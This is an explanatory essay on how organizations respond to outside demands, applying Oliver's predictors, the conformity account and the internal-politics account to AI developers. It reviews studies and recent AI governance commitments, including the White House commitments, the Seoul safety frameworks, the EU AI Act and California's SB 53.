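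Oliver's predictors seem to explain the difference well. Both companies faced the same government, but Google also faced expectations in its home country and had other markets to fall back on, so its multiplicity was higher and its dependence was lower. If Google had stayed and obeyed, however, an analyst could just as easily have attributed that to legal coercion. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had scored both companies and chosen the weights before either responded.

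The theory is more reliable when used to compare two demands that differ in only one or two respects. For example, if Larkfield resisted the amended bill after supporting the original, the most likely reasons would be the loss of discretion and the delay to its product, since the fine and the sender had stayed the same.

### Which predictors held up

A full test of Oliver's theory would score many organizations on all ten predictors and then observe what they did. Researchers have more often studied a few predictors in one industry, and they have rarely based survey questions directly on her article.

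Dependence has the most consistent support. In a doctoral dissertation that predates Oliver's article, Buchko (1990) found that firms that depended more on similar customers had moderately more similar business strategies. Firms with more professional ties to one another were also more alike, which agrees with Oliver's claim about interconnectedness. However, Buchko measured similarity rather than responses to a particular demand, and firms that serve the same kind of customer might choose the same strategy simply because it increases sales.

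Winecoff and Watkins's interviews show dependence in individual companies. They spoke to 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American companies that used AI, most of them in health care, business analytics or fitness. The companies had raised less than $50 million or were at an early stage of funding, and the researchers chose them because new firms rely heavily on outsiders to survive. Thirteen entrepreneurs described "AI" as a label that signals legitimacy to investors and clients but has no precise technical meaning. Many disliked the label but used it anyway. One explained that it "gives credibility that we're on the cutting edge of stuff".

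The entrepreneurs valued careful science, but their investors valued speed and bold promises. The entrepreneurs used the language investors expected and tried to keep their own technical standards in daily work. This is the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, and it is roughly what Oliver would predict for an organization that depends on outsiders whose expectations conflict with its own goals.

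The same interviews offer modest support for fit with goals. The entrepreneurs saw privacy regulation as beneficial and consistent with their belief in personal autonomy. Their views of other regulation, including the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for AI medical devices, were more mixed. Both kinds of rule have the force of law, so coercion alone doesn't explain the difference. But people can approve of a rule without obeying it, and Winecoff and Watkins relied on what the entrepreneurs told them. Once regulation and funding had emerged as themes, the researchers also began recruiting companies that could tell them more about both, so the interviews are better for understanding how the predictors work than for measuring their strength.

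*From Resistance to Opportunity-Seeking* (2014), Pedersen and Gwozdz's survey of 400 fashion companies, supports a narrower form of multiplicity. Inconsistent pressure within a single group shaped the companies' responses, but conflicts between groups, such as customers and regulators, did not. One possible reason is that a company can give each group something different, such as a detailed report for the regulator and a simple label for shoppers, but can't do this when half its shoppers want organic cotton and the other half want low prices. If the result holds elsewhere, inconsistent demands within a group predict a company's response better than the number of groups that disagree about the company.

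The evidence on expected legitimacy is mostly indirect. Goodstein's 1994 study of how employers responded to work and family issues added organizational size to the factors Oliver listed under cause. Large organizations are more visible and answer to more people, so they should have more legitimacy to lose. Gutiérrez Rincón reports that larger employers did acquiesce more, which counts against the resource dependence argument that size helps organizations resist, at least on family policy. But size is only a rough proxy for expected legitimacy, because large employers can also afford more benefits. Tu and Song cite a more direct case, in which American companies joined a voluntary government programme for energy-saving lighting to gain legitimacy and reduce official supervision.

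Goodstein also found that compromise was the most common response among employers of every size. But when Tu and Song reviewed 36 studies published between 2007 and 2015, they found that acquiescence was the most common response, followed by avoidance, and that only a few companies chose defiance or manipulation. The type of demand may explain part of this difference. An employer can easily conform in part by offering flexible hours without a nursery, whereas a company usually either has a certificate or doesn't.

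The high rate of acquiescence doesn't prove that legal coercion works. Only six of the 36 studies examined pressure from laws and government policies alone, while half examined only norms, such as industry standards and expectations of social responsibility. Companies also varied in how they responded to legal pressure, and some resisted a government policy on farm water storage, for example. Oliver's prediction about coercion remains plausible, but we can't tell from these studies how large the effect is.

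The evidence is weakest for uncertainty. Buchko found no significant difference in similarity between firms that perceived a lot of uncertainty and firms that perceived little. This doesn't support the idea that uncertain firms become more alike, but one null result from before Oliver's article can't refute her prediction, particularly if managers copy others only in the early stages of a crisis.

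Other research identifies influences missing from Oliver's list. Gutiérrez Rincón argues that heavy media coverage pushes organizations toward compromise, and that past decisions can make a new demand harder to accept when an organization has built its equipment and skills around one way of working. Tu and Song add an organization's belief that it can withstand the consequences of resisting. They also cite a study of companies that faced a government request to disclose carbon emissions. Chief executives with a Master of Business Administration degree were more inclined to comply, and those who had qualified as lawyers were more inclined to avoid disclosure. This result is hard to explain with a theory that looks mainly at the pressure, because the difference lay in who ran the company. Pache and Santos later built their criticism of Oliver around the people inside organizations.

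## Two rival explanations: conformity and internal politics

Oliver's ten predictors are things managers would have reason to consider when they face a demand. Using them to predict behaviour assumes that somebody in the organization does consider them and that the organization then acts as one. Many institutional theorists think organizations usually conform without comparing the options, and that when a law is vague, organizations settle among themselves what conforming to it means. The management scholars Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos doubted that organizations act as one. In their account, an organization contains groups with different loyalties, and its response depends on which groups are present and how strong they are.

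### Conformity without calculation

Larkfield's founders set up the company with a personnel department, an annual audit and a code of conduct. Nobody made a case for these things, because the founders had never seen a serious company without them. An analyst who scored the code of conduct on Oliver's predictors could easily find reasons for it, such as gaining the good opinion of investors, that the founders might never have thought of.

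Oliver allowed for this, since habit and imitation are two of her forms of acquiescence. She disagrees with the conformity account about how much of organizational life they cover. If that account is right, deliberate choice is fairly rare, and researchers probably overestimate how common it is because they study disputes. When a company fights one regulation, newspapers and case studies describe the fight, but almost nothing is written about the hundreds of rules it followed that year without discussion.

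The broadest evidence on conformity comes from Heugens and Lander's *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 144 earlier studies to estimate average relationships. Heugens and Lander found that organizations under more coercive, mimetic or normative pressure conformed more, but the relationships were modest, so organizations under similar pressure must still have differed a great deal in how much they conformed. Organizations that conformed also tended to have better results and better reputations.

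The finding on results fits poorly with Meyer and Rowan's view that social rules often conflict with efficiency. It is also hard to use against Oliver, because if conforming improves results, a manager who calculates will conform, and so will one who never thinks about it. Researchers can't distinguish these two managers from a correlation between pressure and conformity, however many studies they combine.

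### How employers came to define the law

The more distinctive claim in the conformity account is that organizations subject to a vague law usually help decide what it means. Employers did this with equal employment law when they promoted affirmative action offices as proof of compliance. Oliver, by contrast, treated legal coercion as an outside pressure with a fixed meaning, which an organization then obeys or resists.

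In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Lauren Edelman studied this process in the American workplace. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but didn't require employers to hear workers' complaints internally. Employers nevertheless began setting up formal grievance procedures for nonunion workers. Edelman attributed this to the new laws, which had made arbitrary treatment of employees look improper in general. An employer with a written procedure could show that it treated people fairly.

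Edelman tested this with the histories of about fifty employers. She used event-history analysis, which estimates how likely an organization is to adopt a practice at a given time if it hasn't already. She found that grievance procedures spread after the civil rights laws, and that employers with closer ties to government tended to adopt them sooner. If the procedures were simply good management, there would be no particular reason for them to spread in that period.

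Sutton, Dobbin, Meyer and Scott (1994) used the same method on a larger scale in *The Legalization of the Workplace*. They followed nearly 300 American employers from 1955 to 1985 and recorded when each adopted disciplinary hearings and grievance procedures for non-union salaried and hourly staff. They compared two kinds of explanation. The first was that adoption depended on an employer's internal structure and its position in the labour market. A large employer, for example, might need formal rules to manage its staff. The second was that employers were responding to uncertainty about equal employment law, and that personnel professionals had told them how to comply. The results strongly favoured the second explanation.

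The professionals matter to the argument because they had an interest in what the law was taken to require. A personnel manager who persuades her employer that the law calls for a grievance procedure also creates work for her department. She may sincerely believe it, having heard it from other personnel managers at a conference. Once most large employers have a procedure, a judge deciding whether an employer behaved reasonably can treat having one as evidence of what reasonable employers do. In 1998 the US Supreme Court allowed employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors if they could show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies they offered. A complaint procedure could thus help an employer defend itself in court, although the statute, passed more than thirty years earlier,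 hadn't mentioned one.

The same thing could happen to Larkfield. Suppose a new law requires "appropriate safeguards" on dangerous models and carries a large fine. Larkfield hires a compliance chief from a rival, and she brings the rival's template. Within a few years every developer uses some version of it, and the regulator, who has no better benchmark, begins to treat it as the meaning of "appropriate". The developers have then written the standard they all comply with, without having to lobby for it, yet by Oliver's predictors their compliance is a clear success for legal coercion.

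These studies show that the law changed what employers did without specifying what they should do. They provide weaker evidence on whether employers calculated the benefits of what they adopted. An employer that adopts a grievance procedure because its lawyers expect it to help in court is making the sort of judgment Oliver described, but its adoption date cannot distinguish it from an employer that copied its neighbours. The studies also recorded whether a procedure existed, but not whether employees who complained received a fair hearing or a form letter.

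### Conflict between groups inside an organization

Pache and Santos set out the internal account in *When Worlds Collide* (2010). They first asked which organizational fields produce conflicting demands. One condition is fragmentation, meaning that an organization depends on many outside parties who don't coordinate with each other. The other concerns how concentrated power is among those parties.

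A dominant party, such as a ministry that funds and licenses every school in a country, can settle disagreements before they reach the organizations below it. If nobody has much power, organizations face many incompatible demands but can safely ignore most of them. The difficult case lies between these, in a fragmented field where a few parties can enforce their demands but none can overrule the others. Pache and Santos called such a field moderately centralized. Larkfield would be in one if its regulator could fine it, its cloud supplier could cut off its computing power and its investors could withhold the next round of funding, but none of the three could give orders to the others.

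Whether the organization can tolerate a conflict depends partly on whether the conflict is over means or goals. In a conflict over means, Larkfield's regulator and its largest customers might both want safe models but disagree about whether publishing test results helps. In a conflict over goals, a coalition of scientists might believe Larkfield exists to make AI safe and should give up market share if necessary, while its investors believe it exists to win the market. Pache and Santos thought conflicts over goals are much harder to settle, because people who disagree about means can trade concessions, whereas conceding the organization's purpose can feel like a betrayal.

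The other part of their explanation is internal representation, which means that some people inside the organization are committed to one side of the conflict. They may have learned that commitment in professional training or an earlier job, or an outside party may have placed them in the organization, as an investor does when it appoints a director. It makes a great difference to Larkfield whether the scientists' coalition is entirely outside the company or also has forty sympathizers in the research department.

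An organization may have no side represented internally, one side, or several. Combining these three cases with the distinction between means and goals gives six situations. The table applies this reasoning to Larkfield.

| Sides represented inside Larkfield | Conflict over means: publish test results or keep them private | Conflict over goals: put safety or market share first |
|---|---|---|
| None | Compromise. Managers don't care which method wins, so they publish a summary and share the rest privately. | Avoidance. No middle position satisfies both sides and nobody inside wants a fight, so managers use vague language and limit scrutiny. |
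| One | Compromise that leans toward the represented side, or avoidance. Staff who favour secrecy give up a little detail to keep the regulator content. | Defiance, or manipulation if Larkfield has enough influence. Staff regard the other side's demand as wrong and see no reason to hide it. |
| Several | Compromise after internal bargaining. Both groups want safe models and have to go on working together. | If one group is stronger, it imposes its goal and Larkfield resists the other side's demand. If they are evenly matched, paralysis or breakup. |

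The outcomes in the last cell, paralysis and breakup, have no place in Oliver's typology. A paralysed organization doesn't choose any of her five responses, because each group can block the other's choice. If Larkfield's researchers can refuse to finish a model and its sales executives can refuse to fund more tests, the company may miss every deadline without complying with anyone's demands. An analyst who saw only the missed deadlines might mistake this for avoidance. A breakup is easier to recognize because one group leaves, perhaps to start a rival company and pursue the goal it couldn't establish at the old one.

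### The charge against Oliver's model

Pache and Santos argued that Oliver's model is too imprecise when demands conflict. The model holds that such multiplicity makes acquiescence unlikely, but it doesn't specify whether an organization will choose compromise, avoidance, defiance or manipulation. A prediction of "some kind of resistance" will be right in nearly every such case, but it matters a great deal to a regulator whether a company will offer a deal or sue.

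Oliver could answer that her other predictors narrow the choice. A company that depends heavily on both sources of pressure has good reason to compromise, and one that depends on neither can defy them with little risk. But without agreed weights for the predictors, an analyst can still adjust the prediction afterward to fit what the company did.

The internal account has a similar weakness, though. Outsiders often learn who was represented inside a company, and how strong they were, only from the dispute itself. If Larkfield defies the scientists' coalition, an observer may infer from the defiance that the coalition had few supporters inside the company. People can also disagree about whether a conflict concerns means or goals, and each side has an incentive to choose the description that helps it. A manager who wants a compromise will say that everyone shares the same aims, while a campaigner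 will say that the company's refusal to publish reveals what it really cares about. The model predicts more than Oliver's only if somebody has recorded the groups, their power and the type of conflict beforehand.

### Which department the managers listen to

Delmas and Toffel (2008), in *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, examined a milder form of internal influence. They asked why industrial plants under similar pressure adopt different environmental practices, and suspected that it depends on which headquarters department influences the plant manager. Each department passes on the concerns of the people it deals with. Lawyers deal with regulators and with complaints from communities, activists and the press, while marketing staff talk to customers and watch competitors.

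The study examined two voluntary practices that appeal to different audiences. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing environmental effects, and many large manufacturers encourage their suppliers to adopt it. A plant that adopts it must set targets, audit itself and commit to obeying the applicable regulations, but it need not meet any particular level of environmental performance beyond that. In government programmes such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's WasteWise, companies agree with regulators to do more than the law requires. Lawyers have some reason to like the government programmes and to distrust ISO 14001, since an audit can make a company aware of its own violations.

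In late 2003, Delmas and Toffel sent questionnaires to the managers responsible for environmental matters at 3,160 American plants in heavily polluting industries. They received 536 replies, a response rate of 17 percent, and could use 493. Of these plants, 48 percent had neither adopted ISO 14001 nor joined a government programme, 28 percent had adopted only ISO 14001, 11 percent had joined only a government programme, and 13 percent had done both. Practices therefore varied widely among plants that were all subject to American environmental law.

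The study separated the pressure on a plant from the pressure its managers noticed. Delmas and Toffel measured the first with public data, such as the environmental policies of the plant's state and the spread of ISO 14001 among the industries that buy its products. They measured the second by asking the manager how strongly each outside group had influenced the plant. They could then compare the influence of headquarters departments with that of the plant's environment.

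The departments' influence seemed to matter more than the pressure measured in the public data. The standardized coefficients below give the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in a predictor. For pressure from regulators, communities, activists and the media, the coefficient was 0.36 for the legal department's influence and 0.07 for the public data, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. For pressure from customers, suppliers and competitors, it was 0.55 for the marketing department's influence and 0.24 for the public data.

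That comparison probably overstates the departments' influence. The same manager rated both the departments and the outside groups, using similar questions and the same five-point scale, so managers who tend to give high ratings would create a correlation between the two. Delmas and Toffel checked for this and found no single pattern dominating the answers, but their check can't rule out the problem. The public data were also crude. Some of the state measures dated from 1989, and all of them described a whole state, so they would miss local anger about a particular plant.

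The pressure managers perceived also correlated with what their plants did. Plants whose managers felt more pressure from customers, suppliers and competitors were further along in adopting ISO 14001 (coefficient 0.40). Delmas and Toffel translate this into two points on their five-point adoption scale, but they appear to have read a standardized coefficient as if it were in scale units. Given the spread of the plants' answers, about 0.7 of a point is more plausible. Plants whose managers felt more pressure from regulators and communities were somewhat more likely to join government programmes (coefficient 0.16). These plants were also predicted to avoid ISO 14001, but that tendency was weaker still and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

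The survey gives the internal account moderate support. It suggests that two plants can face the same regulators but perceive different amounts of pressure from them, a difference that a list of the pressure's features would miss. But a lawyer can pass on a regulator's concerns without being committed to them, and the survey didn't cover whether the departments fought. The results are also compatible with the conformity account, because plants that sold to industries where ISO 14001 was common were more likely to adopt it, even after controlling for the pressure their managers reported.

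### Deliberate and unplanned decoupling

In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen studied 17 multinational corporations in seven sectors, in groups of two or three matched by industry, size and geographic spread. In each group, at least one company had put its social responsibility policies into practice, and at least one had done so only partly or hardly at all. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions.

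The companies' formal commitments were almost identical. All 17 mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements, published ethical codes and reported at least partly under a common international guideline. Sixteen had joined the United Nations Global Compact, whose members promise responsible conduct and monitor themselves. The one company that hadn't joined was among the best at putting its policies into practice.

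The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that reliably accompanied success or failure. They considered whether outsiders could find out what a company did, whether outsiders agreed on what it should do, whether its managers saw social responsibility as an opportunity or mainly as a way to reduce risk, and whether those managers agreed on what the company owed society.

Two combinations led to decoupling. In three companies, concealment was easy, managers mostly wanted to reduce risk, and they had no shared view of the company's responsibilities. Both insiders and outsiders described the gap between policy and practice as deliberate. The staff responsible for social responsibility worked in the communications or corporate relations department, which suggests their employers treated the role as public relations. One executive described his company's attitude as "I do things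 well and I tell them even better." Crilly and colleagues call this evasive decoupling, and it closely matches Oliver's concealment tactic.

Three other companies decoupled without planning to. Their managers disagreed about what the company owed society, and so did outsiders. These companies were in chemicals and high technology, where outsiders could find out a lot about them, so concealment would have been a poor strategy. Headquarters set one policy for everyone, but regional or product managers interpreted it in their own ways or never learned how to carry it out. A representative of an environmental group who had visited one company's factories in China said that headquarters didn't have enough information about conditions there. At another company, a regional head said he had withdrawn from a project with an education ministry because it lacked local acceptance.

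This unplanned gap between policy and practice is a problem for Oliver's typology because an outsider who saw a factory ignoring its company's published policy would probably call it concealment. The local managers may have acted deliberately, but the leaders who published the policy didn't mean to deceive anyone. It is best to record that practice fell short of policy and that intent differed within the company.

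The study is also hard to reconcile with Pache and Santos. The managers in these companies disagreed about what a business is for. Some thought it should serve shareholders within the law, others that it should look after everyone it affects, and others that it should help solve problems such as poverty. Pache and Santos would expect this internal conflict over goals to cause paralysis or breakup if the sides were evenly matched. Instead, the companies carried on with different units doing different things, which Crilly and colleagues suggest works as a truce. A multinational with forty factories can let managers act on their own views, but a company deciding whether to release a particular model has less room for such a truce, so the prediction of paralysis or breakup may hold better there.

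Expected economic gain, one of Oliver's predictors, explains some of the evidence better than internal division does. Two food and drink companies in the sample faced equally divided outsiders, could hide their practices equally well, and had managers who disagreed among themselves, but only one carried out its policies. Its managers expected business opportunities from doing so, such as access to suppliers' knowledge, while managers at the other company thought mainly of reducing risk.

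The companies that put their policies into practice also give the conformity account some support. At one, a manager recalled that staff learned the founder's social values from their first day and never questioned them. This is conformity without calculation, but to a norm from inside the company rather than from its surroundings. Internal agreement alone wasn't enough to put policies into practice, however. Executives at one mining company agreed that its responsibilities were narrow, and it did very little.

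The two combinations account for only a little more than half of the decoupling in the sample (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), so there must be other causes. Because the interviews come from one period, they also can't show whether managers' disagreement caused the decoupling or resulted from it. Managers might disagree about a policy because it has already failed in their region, and researchers would have to follow companies over several years to find out. Still, the matched pairs are good evidence that the same outside pressure can produce different conduct, and that managers' views are part of the reason.

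### Loyalty to the organization

Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner test of cause because the researcher controls how attached participants feel to an organization. In *A Micro-Institutional Inquiry into Resistance to Environmental Pressures* (2018), Schilke found that people who identify strongly with their organization are more willing to resist outside pressure. One plausible reason is that people who are sure what their organization stands for have less need to look at what others are doing, which would also explain why uncertainty encourages imitation.

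A laboratory organization lasts for an afternoon and its members' careers do not depend on the decision, so the size of the effect in a real company is unknown. The direction of the effect still shows that commitment can work in two ways. Pache and Santos described people committed to one side of a dispute, who press an outside demand from within the organization. Schilke studied attachment to the organization itself, which helps it resist outside demands. A safety researcher at Larkfield may feel loyal both to her profession and to the company. If the regulator asks for her test results, her professional loyalty might lead her to press for publication, while her loyalty to Larkfield might lead her to resent the interference. An analyst therefore needs to know what a company's staff are committed to, as well as how many of them are committed.

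### Where the accounts disagree

The three accounts often predict the same act for different reasons. They come apart on four points.

| Point in dispute | Oliver's predictors | Conformity | Internal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Stronger sanctions bring more compliance. | Organizations adopt visible signs of compliance even without strong sanctions, and help decide what a vague law requires. | The effect depends on whether a group inside takes up the law as its cause. |
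| Conflicting demands | Some form of resistance becomes more likely. | Organizations adopt a formal structure for each demand and let practice drift away from it. | The response depends on whether the conflict is over goals and who is represented. |
| Staff commitment | Staff matter if the company needs them or if a demand fits its goals. | Staff bring their profession's idea of good practice, and the company adopts it as normal. | Committed staff can decide which demands the company accepts and which it fights. |
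| Lobbying | A company lobbies to gain power over a demand. | Companies lobby partly to work out what an unclear rule should mean. | Lobbying expresses the view of the group that controls it, and others inside may disagree. |

The most useful comparison for legal force is between a precise rule and a vague one with the same penalty. Companies should comply with both to a similar degree if Oliver is right, but if Edelman is right, the vague rule should produce plenty of offices and documents whose content depends on the industry.

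When outside demands conflict, researchers can test the internal account by comparing companies that face the same outsiders but employ different people. Crilly and colleagues came close to this with their matched pairs. Similar responses from such companies would count against the internal account. Different responses would support it if they fit the differences between the companies' internal groups, but differences explained by expected profit would favour Oliver.

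The effect of staff commitment is harder to isolate, because the most committed employees are often the hardest to replace. If Larkfield gives way to its leading researchers, a resource dependence theorist will say it did so because it needed them, while Pache and Santos will point to the researchers' commitment. A committed group that the company could easily replace would help separate the two explanations, but staff campaigns at AI companies rarely involve such a group.

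A company's public lobbying is usually consistent with several motives. If Larkfield supports a bill on safety testing, it may want to weaken the final text or to find out what the state will expect. Or its policy staff may simply believe in the bill while its sales staff hate it. The drafts it sends to legislators are better evidence of its motive than its press releases. A company that wants control is likely to ask for powers or exemptions that suit it alone, while one that wants clarity is likely to accept a definition that puts it at some disadvantage. If the policy staff are acting on their own convictions, the company's position is likely to change when they leave.

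## Governments: does legal force bring compliance?

A government can press a company by watching it, as when an inspector reads a factory's emissions records every month, or by threatening it, as when an official threatens a fine unless the records improve. Oliver's predictor of legal coercion doesn't separate the two. Short and Toffel (2010) did separate them in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, and found that surveillance helped companies keep their promises while explicit threats seemed to hinder them.

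The study used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act. Some of these facilities had committed to self-regulation. Such a commitment can be purely symbolic, so Short and Toffel asked when it led to better compliance practices and results. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

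The finding on surveillance agrees with Meyer and Rowan's view that decoupling lasts only while nobody looks closely. Watching competitors may help because a plant that spends money on compliance then has less reason to fear a rival that doesn't. Short and Toffel explain the finding on threats by managers' motives. Those who volunteer to regulate themselves often believe it is right, but those who do it under threat may only want to placate an official.

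But regulators probably threaten the plants they already distrust, and those plants might have broken their promises anyway. A plant's compliance record captures only part of what an inspector knows about it, so the finding on threats is less secure than it appears.

Penalties can still matter a great deal. Ruvinsky's short account of the study, *Virtue or Else*, quotes a commentator who says plenty of data link "big sticks" to better compliance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional deterrence. Their result concerns whether a company keeps a promise it has already made. Frontier developers have made many such promises to governments, most before any law required the same conduct.

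### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. For example, they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system for checking whether companies kept them.

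Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their original wording, and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for instance, it had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole group settled the rest.

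The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because most of them were to do something, not to publish proof of it. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports are consistent only with 17.) A company may protect its weights well without publishing how, since a detailed description could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators, so companies could safely disclose some information.

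Companies did best where a commitment matched what they would have wanted to do anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, but a company can hardly sell a model without describing its capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Expected economic gain explains this pattern better than a general willingness to please the White House does.

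The 92 percent average for marking AI-generated sound and images stands out partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 84 percent, and six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the industry body whose labelling standard many of them follow.

Connections between companies may have helped too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. Oliver would expect this of a densely connected group. But the six were also among the largest and most closely watched developers, so it's hard to attribute the difference to membership itself.

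Wang and colleagues didn't measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so a high score could mean that a company changed its behavior to keep its promise or that it was already doing what it promised. The commitments' vague wording also makes the scores hard to interpret. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A regulator with a stricter definition of protecting children could have concluded from the same facts that Meta had failed.

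### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies promised the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea that they would publish safety frameworks. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework had to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds. The companies were to publish details of the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

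There was already some reason for doubt. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four hadn't yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

When the Seoul deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the sixteen companies had not fully met the commitment, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. This was a demanding test, since a company that published a serious framework but omitted one component would fail, as would a company that published nothing.

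METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead counted how many companies had published frameworks. Its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found twelve, including Meta, and noted that four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. A December 2025 copy of METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

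Twelve out of twenty is a fairly high rate for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. It supports the view that organizations adopt visible signs of compliance even without strong sanctions, although Oliver could attribute the same result to expected legitimacy. Governments, journalists and groups such as METR could all see who had published, which gave the Seoul commitments a form of surveillance that the White House commitments mostly lacked. Ruvinsky quotes Jodi Short making the same point about activists, who "can provide another set of eyeballs."

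Outsiders can see whether a framework exists, but they usually can't see whether a company would hold back a model that crossed one of its thresholds. The promise to stop would burden a company more than any other part of the Seoul text, and is also the hardest to monitor.

### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent evaluator to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all three.

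The outside evaluator is an important addition to the 2023 commitments because someone other than the company will examine its work, although the company hires the evaluator. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Employers had a similar opportunity to set standards when equal employment law left open how they should prove fair treatment. If the six companies agree on what a good audit looks like, a later regulator may well adopt their definition.

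Meta signed the accord fourteen months after publicly refusing to sign a European code that also dealt with safety, so neither resistance nor acceptance describes well how the company responds to safety rules. The two documents differed in length and detail, and the European one was connected to a law.

### A European law with a voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act requires all companies that supply general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as the use of a model to help make chemical weapons or the loss of human control over a model.

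These duties began to apply in August 2025. To help companies meet them, the European Commission had published a voluntary code of practice on July 10, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a French law firm's guide, says that a company that signs the code should be presumed compliant, while one that doesn't must prove its compliance by other means and can expect stricter checks.

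Signing the code is voluntary, but companies' reasons for signing come partly from the law. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to satisfy the Commission, and the code gives it a ready-made way to do so. By Oliver's predictors, even a company that cared nothing for its reputation would have reason to sign. The news site Arab48 reported in October 2026 that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

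Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it wouldn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This defied the Commission's request but not the AI Act, which didn't require a signature. An analyst would have to examine Meta's documentation and training summaries to know how it responded to the act.

A company's signature on the code is, by itself, little evidence of compliance. Mistral signed the code, whose safety chapter calls for a safety and security framework, but in December 2025 METR still listed it as having published none. Mistral may still be complying, because the safety chapter applies only to models that pose large-scale risks, and a company can write a framework for a regulator without publishing it.

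For its first year, the law imposed duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

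The Commission used its new powers before the end of that month by sending formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not joined informal talks with the Commission's AI Office.

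A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies still had no summary, which suggests that a law doesn't produce even a simple document when nobody enforces it. Calculating the rate of noncompliance would require the total number of suppliers. Some of the companies may also have broken no rule, because models on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply.

These requests resemble surveillance more than the explicit threats that Short and Toffel studied, because they come before any formal finding of wrongdoing. But they still carry some threat. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office headed them "Simple request for information" and warns that they were less simple than the heading suggests. A company that sends misleading information risks a fine, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can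 examine the model itself.

By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, but it hadn't named the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to answer, but it also prevents customers and campaigners from adding their own pressure.

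### California and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Besides publishing a safety framework, these companies must review it every year, publish a report on each new model before deploying it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

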